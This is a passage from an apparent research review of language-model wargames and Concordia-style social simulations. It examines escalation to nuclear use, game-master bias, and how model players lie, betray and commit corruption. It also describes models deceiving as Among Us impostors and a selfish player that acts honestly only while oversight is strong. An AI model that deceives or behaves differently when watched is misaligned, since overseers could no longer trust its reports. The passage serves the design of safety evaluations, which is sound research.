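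Code, not a language model, resolved these moves. Each option has a hidden value between −95 and 1,000. A full-scale conventional assault, for instance, is worth 80, and a limited nuclear strike is worth 450. The code compares the two sides' values, and the side with the higher value gains territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points wins the game.

So force works in this world because, under the rules, a higher choice generally gains more ground that turn, whatever the opponent does. Both sides also lose forces in heavy fighting, but territory decides who wins. The players saw only verbal descriptions of the options, without the values, but they could learn from the results of earlier turns that choosing a higher option than the opponent was advantageous.

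One rule gives players a reason to use a nuclear weapon early. A threat against the opponent's cities is worth 850, but the code counts it as 350 until somebody has used a nuclear weapon. Payne included the rule to preserve the distinction between threatening and acting. But a player who wants its largest threats to count in full has to use a nuclear weapon or wait for the other side to use one.

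The code adds provocations too. Any nuclear-level action, even announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, has a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that moves it one to three steps up the ladder. The opponent doesn't learn that it was an accident. Three games reached full strategic nuclear war, two of them because an accident escalated a less extreme action chosen by GPT-5.2.

A forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that they always increase the violence. The objection is fair because, although real misunderstandings can make a crisis worse, lost orders and broken equipment can also stop an attack. Even a 10% chance of an accident per action adds up to an 88% chance of at least one accident over 20 nuclear-level actions.

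The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the players were told that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation". GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suggests that post-training on human preferences makes the model reluctant to escalate until defeat looks certain, but says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

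Even so, the players were not peaceful. They had milder options on every turn, and accidents can't explain why none of them made even a symbolic concession. But the 95% figure describes these models under rules and instructions that favour escalation, so it doesn't measure how warlike they are in general. It also provides no information about language models as game masters.

### Do such games say anything about real crises?

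Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to a different use of Payne's results. They argue that wargames exist to study how people judge and decide under pressure, and that treating games between language models as wargames is a "category error" because those games produce data about language models.

This objection is hard for a Simulationist to answer. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there is no base rate to show whether 95% is too high or by how much. Payne accepts part of the objection and writes that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

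League and Dawson, in their War on the Rocks article, give a different reason for running games between models. They expect AI systems to advise real leaders, so the systems' behaviour is worth studying for its own sake. The reason is a good one, but it doesn't mean that models can substitute for human players.

Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the escalation that goes further than Rivera and colleagues' conjecture. Governments contribute to reporting bias by exaggerating their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only if others believe it. The doubts officials express in private rarely reach the public or a model's training data.

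The same argument complicates their recommendation that human officials use language models as aids, including for judging whether an unusual move is plausible. If the available text makes threats look firmer than they are, a model in that role could overestimate how often a country carries them out.

League and Dawson doubt that training text is the main cause. In their few runs, the players avoided war until one side received an explicit goal. Their game also let players write their own moves, whereas Payne's offered a menu, and they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the format of the moves. This would test the first route well, but it wouldn't vary the game master.

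Their article also contains an anecdote that fits the plausibility view. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A game master with the same tendency might reproduce historical events even after the players had removed the causes.

### Changing only the game master

The table compares the main studies, including Snow Globe.

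| Study | Who chose the moves | Who resolved them | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Five language models | Code for the figures, GPT-3.5 for the story | Players, scenarios |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Experts and two language models | Nobody, because a script fixed the events | Players, briefings |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B | A language model updated the world | Temperature, players' prompts |
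| Payne | Three language models | Code | Players, scenarios |
| Hogan and Brennen | Language models | A language model | Players' personas |

The evidence for the first route is good. Language models acting as players choose force, sometimes very readily, although how often depends heavily on their goals, deadlines and instructions. Payne's games show that rules can create the second route without any language model. The evidence on language models as game masters is little more than sample texts, which differ. Snow Globe's sample adds defections and unrest, while the one from Rivera and colleagues mostly repeats the players' orders.

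The missing experiment would keep the players' moves fixed and change only the game master. It could use the simulation data that Rivera and colleagues released, which cover five models and three scenarios. With ten 14-day runs for each model in each scenario, that makes 2,100 days of orders. A researcher could give the same orders and history to several game masters, then record whether attacks succeeded, whether peace offers had any effect, and whether anything hostile happened that nobody had ordered. The people recording these outcomes should not know which game master wrote each text, and they should ignore its tone.

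One of the game masters should be ordinary code that draws outcomes from fixed odds. People will disagree about those odds, but the language models can be compared with each other without them. If one model adds a border incident on 5% of quiet days and another does so on 20%, at least one of those rates is wrong. The table shows what the dramatic view and two versions of the agreeable view predict, relative to correct odds.

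| The game master's habit | Routine orders only | A peace offer | An attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours drama | More incidents that nobody ordered | Talks collapse more often | The fighting spreads more often |
| Favours harmony | Fewer incidents | Talks succeed more often | A ceasefire follows more often |
| Favours whoever acts | No change | Talks succeed more often | The attack succeeds more often |

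If the plausibility view is right, reruns will vary too little, with each kind of situation getting its stock outcome nearly every time. If rules can control the bias, the game masters' results will move closer together once code draws the main outcomes. That control is incomplete if incidents that no player ordered remain just as common in the game masters' prose.

Researchers could also run the same game master with and without the request for creativity in Rivera and colleagues' prompt, which would show how much of any bias towards war or peace comes from that request.

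A second stage would measure how much the rulings influence the players. Rivera and colleagues recommend pausing a simulation just before a possible escalation and rerunning it several times to see how consistently the players escalate. A researcher could do this with several sets of runs, giving the players a different game master's account of the previous day in each set. Suppose players order force in 5% of runs after a plain summary and in 15% after one with an invented border incident. Two-thirds of the force in the second set would then be due to the game master, even though all of it would appear in the log as the players' choices. If the two rates are about the same, Rivera and colleagues were probably right that their choice of game master made little difference.

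## Whether lies, secrets and betrayal can succeed in the simulation

An attack is public, so the game master mostly has to decide whether it works. A theft or a lie also has to stay hidden through every later ruling that touches on it. A secret with a 2% chance of exposure each turn survives ten turns 82% of the time, but only 35% of the time if the game master's bias towards revealing secrets raises that chance to 10%.

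The game master has a lot of power over whether a deception succeeds. Its prompt usually contains every player's secrets, because it needs them to work out what happens. It decides which players notice an event, and therefore what evidence they have. If the target of a lie is a minor character, such as a guard, the game master also decides whether the guard believes it. If the target is another player, that player's model decides, but it may be reading the game master's account of the liar. The wording of that account can affect the reply. The model may respond differently to "Bob stammers an explanation" than to "Bob explains where he was", even though the lie is the same.

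### One theft, three chances of exposure

Suppose the treasurer of a village fund takes 50 coins from the chest while a clerk works in the next room. A week later an auditor finds the money missing, and the treasurer blames a counting error. The table gives invented probabilities that the theft stays hidden at each point, first at realistic odds and then with a bias of 15 percentage points towards disclosure or reconciliation.

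| Ruling | Realistic odds | With the lean |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk notices nothing | 70% | 55% |
| The auditor accepts the explanation | 60% | 45% |
| Nothing reopens the matter in the next month | 80% | 65% |
| The theft stays hidden throughout | 34% | 16% |

At the first point, a biased game master might let the clerk hear coins clink. At the second, it might have the auditor remember counting the money twice. At the third, it might write sudden guilt into the treasurer's next observation, so that the treasurer confesses and the village forgives the theft. Each of these events could happen in a real village, but together they halve the thief's chances of getting away with it.

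An agreeableness prior would favour the confession. A narrative prior would also favour exposure, because secrets in stories rarely stay hidden. But a game master that favours whoever is acting, as the Call of Cthulhu test suggested, would help the treasurer take the coins and later help the auditor investigate. So the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

### One model writing both sides

The best-known evidence that access to everyone's secrets changes a simulation comes from models that write conversations. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of characters private goals in 90 social situations. In one version, a single model saw both characters' goals and wrote the whole conversation. In another, two separate players each saw only their own information. The researchers ran 450 conversations per version with each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B,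 and GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals.

The single author scored significantly higher overall. Two tasks help explain why. In one, strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. In the other, a buyer and a seller haggle.

| Measure | One model writes both sides | Separate players |
|---|---|---|
| Point at which the shared friend's name first comes up (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.13 | 0.39 |
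| Haggling that ends in a deal | 94% | 30% |

In one conversation written by the single author, a guest asks a stranger, "do you know Jacob?", and Jacob happens to be their mutual friend.

A third version, in which separate players could read each other's secrets, distinguishes the effect of knowing those secrets from the effect of controlling both sides of the conversation. These players matched the single author's scores in the search for a shared friend but did significantly worse in the haggling, even though they knew the other side's price.

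A game master in Concordia falls between these versions. It has the secrets but doesn't write the players' words, so the 94% is a poor guide to how often its players would make deals. The figure is more relevant when the game master voices minor characters, because it then controls one side of the conversation and can decide how the exchange turns out.

Human raters found the single author's conversations more natural than those between separate players. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the single author's conversations, separate players picked up its habits and made deals 93% of the time, although they barely improved at finding shared friends. The study has no human haggling for comparison, so the single author's original deal rate of 94% may be too high and the separate players' 30% may be too low. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with current models.

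### Secrets that reach the wrong player

The closest recent work tests whether a model can hold back what its character couldn't know. In an example from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A character who speaks no Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. The model can read the Spanish, but its character shouldn't know what it means.

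Each scene has a twin in which only the hidden object and place differ. The leak score is the percentage of replies that mention the scene's own secret minus the percentage that mention the twin's, which cancels out lucky guesses. Eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored 67 points on average for speech in an unknown language and 72 for speech out of earshot. In another set of scenes, they scored 61 for hidden actions and 72 for private messages. The secrets also affected what characters did: when four of the models had to choose one of two places to search, changing the hidden fact shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points. In the village, a clerk with this fault would go straight to where the treasurer hid the coins.

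Most of the models answered correctly when Zhang asked what the character could perceive, but then leaked the secret anyway. So a designer can't check a game master just by asking it whether the clerk saw the theft.

Leading commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored no more than 1 point in the main tests, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36 in one of them. Good behaviour sometimes depended on the prompt's format. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0 to 21 points when the same kind of scene had a different layout, character description and question.

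These models were acting as players, but two other tests come closer to a game master's work. When the open-weight models wrote the character's line as the scene's author, they leaked almost as much as they had as players. When they narrated the scene, they gave away the hidden fact nearly every time. A storyteller may reveal it, but a game master's description can become a player's observation, so if the system sends one description to everyone in the building, the clerk learns about the theft.

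Filtering the input in code cut the average leak from 61 points to zero, and characters still used the information they were allowed to have. The filter replaced each event that a character couldn't perceive with whatever remained visible, such as a colleague putting something away. But the filter needs a correct record of who perceived what. Zhang's scenes came with one, whereas in an open-ended simulation the game master often has to create it, so the filter can protect the treasurer's secret only after the game master has ruled that the clerk saw nothing.

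Deception can also fail because the simulation loses track of a false belief. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) tested how Concordia tracks characters' beliefs when it runs on GPT-4o-mini. In one scene, a character asks another to open a window with a broken handle, and the test varied which of them knew about the handle. The game master condensed each action into an event statement and then worked out its effects on the characters. In some cases the event statement omitted a belief that the effects depended on. GPT-4o-mini also rated the effects for coherence, and its average ratings never exceeded 2.11 out of 5. The model is small and old, but any game master that summarises events could make the same mistake. If the summary records that coins are missing but omits that the auditor blames a counting error, the treasurer's lie fails even though no character has discovered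 it.

### What the Concordia Contest measured

Concordia's largest public test of social skill was a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams submitted players without knowing which situations or partners the players would face. The scenarios were variations on five themes: contestants on a reality show, friends choosing a pub, fruit merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders.

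A language-model scoring system assigned points based on the outcomes that the game master produced. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, negotiation, coordination and following conventions each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for them.

The players may have argued badly, but persuasion can also fail because the listeners never change their minds, or because the game master writes that a good speech persuaded no one. Similarly, punishing a strike-breaker has no effect if the game master doesn't let the other workers notice. Smith and colleagues report results for only one language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and did not test the effect of changing the game master. Entrants complained that a change of evaluation model partway through the contest had disrupted their performance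 baselines. This suggests the scores depended on the underlying model, but it doesn't show whether the players or the game master caused the difference.

The contest offers little evidence about deceit. Its designers mostly chose situations that reward cooperation and in which betrayal tends to lower a player's own score. The only theme they labelled as involving hidden information was the choice of pub, where the hidden fact is that a pub has closed.

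### Poor villains, capable liars

Few lies may succeed simply because the players are bad liars. Yi and colleagues found that models portrayed villains less faithfully than heroes. Among villains' negative traits, hypocrisy and deceit had the highest average penalties, at 3.55 and 3.54. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to get into a rival's tower. In the original story she uses seduction and disguise, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she gives away valuable information.

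However, villains described as loyal had an even higher penalty, 3.74, so deceit was not uniquely difficult. Model raters assigned these penalties for breaking character, and a villain can be out of character and still tell a lie that people believe.

Games with outcomes computed by code give a better idea of whether models can deceive. In Among Us, hidden impostors try to kill the crew, and the survivors discuss whom to eject. In the version that *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes, the game ends when the impostors equal the crew in number, the crew ejects all the impostors, or the crew finishes its tasks. The other players show what they believe by their votes, so no game master has to rule on whether a lie is convincing.

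*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that impostors played by Llama-3.3-70B won 51% of games. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make the impostors more honest cut their win rate to 5% with one method and 20% with another, with no measurable loss of ability. Much of their success therefore came from dishonesty, which the game's code allowed to succeed. According to a finding cited in *Lies We Can See* (2026), models in this game equivocate far more than they tell outright lies, so a count of false statements would miss most of their dishonesty.

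Deceivers also benefit from weak opponents. In *SocialGym* (2026), nine of ten models were no more reliable than chance at finding hidden opponents in at least one of six games. But players can also give away secrets without a game master's involvement. In Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word, and even the strongest models often revealed it while explaining whom they suspected.

Wrongdoing is also common in some Concordia simulations. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had models play the institutions of three stylised governments. A separate model looked for bribery, fraud and similar abuses.

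| Model playing the institutions | Central planning | Mixed economy with elected parliament | Federal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75% of runs | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |

Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs, but a Concordia game master clearly doesn't always prevent corruption. The researchers designed theirs to react to players and never to introduce corruption itself, but they can't rule out that how it passed on messages and resolved disputes explains part of the difference between governments. They also counted corruption whether or not the other players found out, so the figures don't measure how well players kept secrets.

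### Honest players or a revealing game master

The rate of successful deception in a simulation is the rate of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose players try to deceive in 10% of runs. If 60% of attempts work, 6% of runs contain a successful deception. If the game master tends to reveal deceptions and lets only 10% of attempts work, equally dishonest players succeed in only 1% of runs, and a safety test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of showing no successful deception.

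Counting attempts is therefore better than counting successes. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) does this in a sustainability game by comparing what players publicly declare with what they then do. *Four Bridges* (2026) gives one player private information without assigning anyone a deceptive role, so any deceit is the player's own choice.

But the game master can also influence how often players attempt betrayal. Suppose a player gains 3 points from a betrayal that stays hidden and loses 6 from one that is exposed. The player gains on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. At a realistic 20%, the expected gain is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 points. If the game master exposes half of all betrayals, the expected loss is 1.5 points. A player with no scruples would then behave honestly after seeing a few betrayals punished, and could start deceiving again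 where oversight is weaker.

Models respond to incentives of this kind. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play social dilemmas with fixed payoffs and no game master, and told each to maximise its own points. The recent models nearly always defected in one-off games. The study then added rules that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player, and put average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

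| Rules added to the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Players see their partners' past behaviour, and whom those partners had faced | 0.23 |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 0.59 |
| Players can delegate their choice to a mediator | 0.70 |
| Players can agree on binding payments | 0.80 |

The same six models produced all these figures, so the differences came from the rules. In a simulation like Concordia, the game master may control the equivalents of these rules, such as whether word of a betrayal spreads or whether a broken promise has consequences. We therefore can't credit a high cooperation rate there to the players alone. The contest and *CoopEval* used different models and instructions, so we can't tell from their scores how much a game master adds.

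For a safety test, a low rate of successful deceit is reassuring only if deceit could have worked. Researchers could check this with a scripted thief, having the same treasurer take the same coins and tell the same lie a few hundred times under each game master, and again with code that decides at fixed odds whether the clerk notices. If one game master exposes the thief in 95% of runs and another in 40%, the choice of game master could decide whether a model passes the test. If nearly every run ends in exposure, counting successful deceptions can't distinguish an honest model from a dishonest one. A game master that exposes the thief too rarely would make models look more dangerous than they are.

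The test should also report first-turn attempts separately, because at that point no ruling has shown players how likely they are to be caught.
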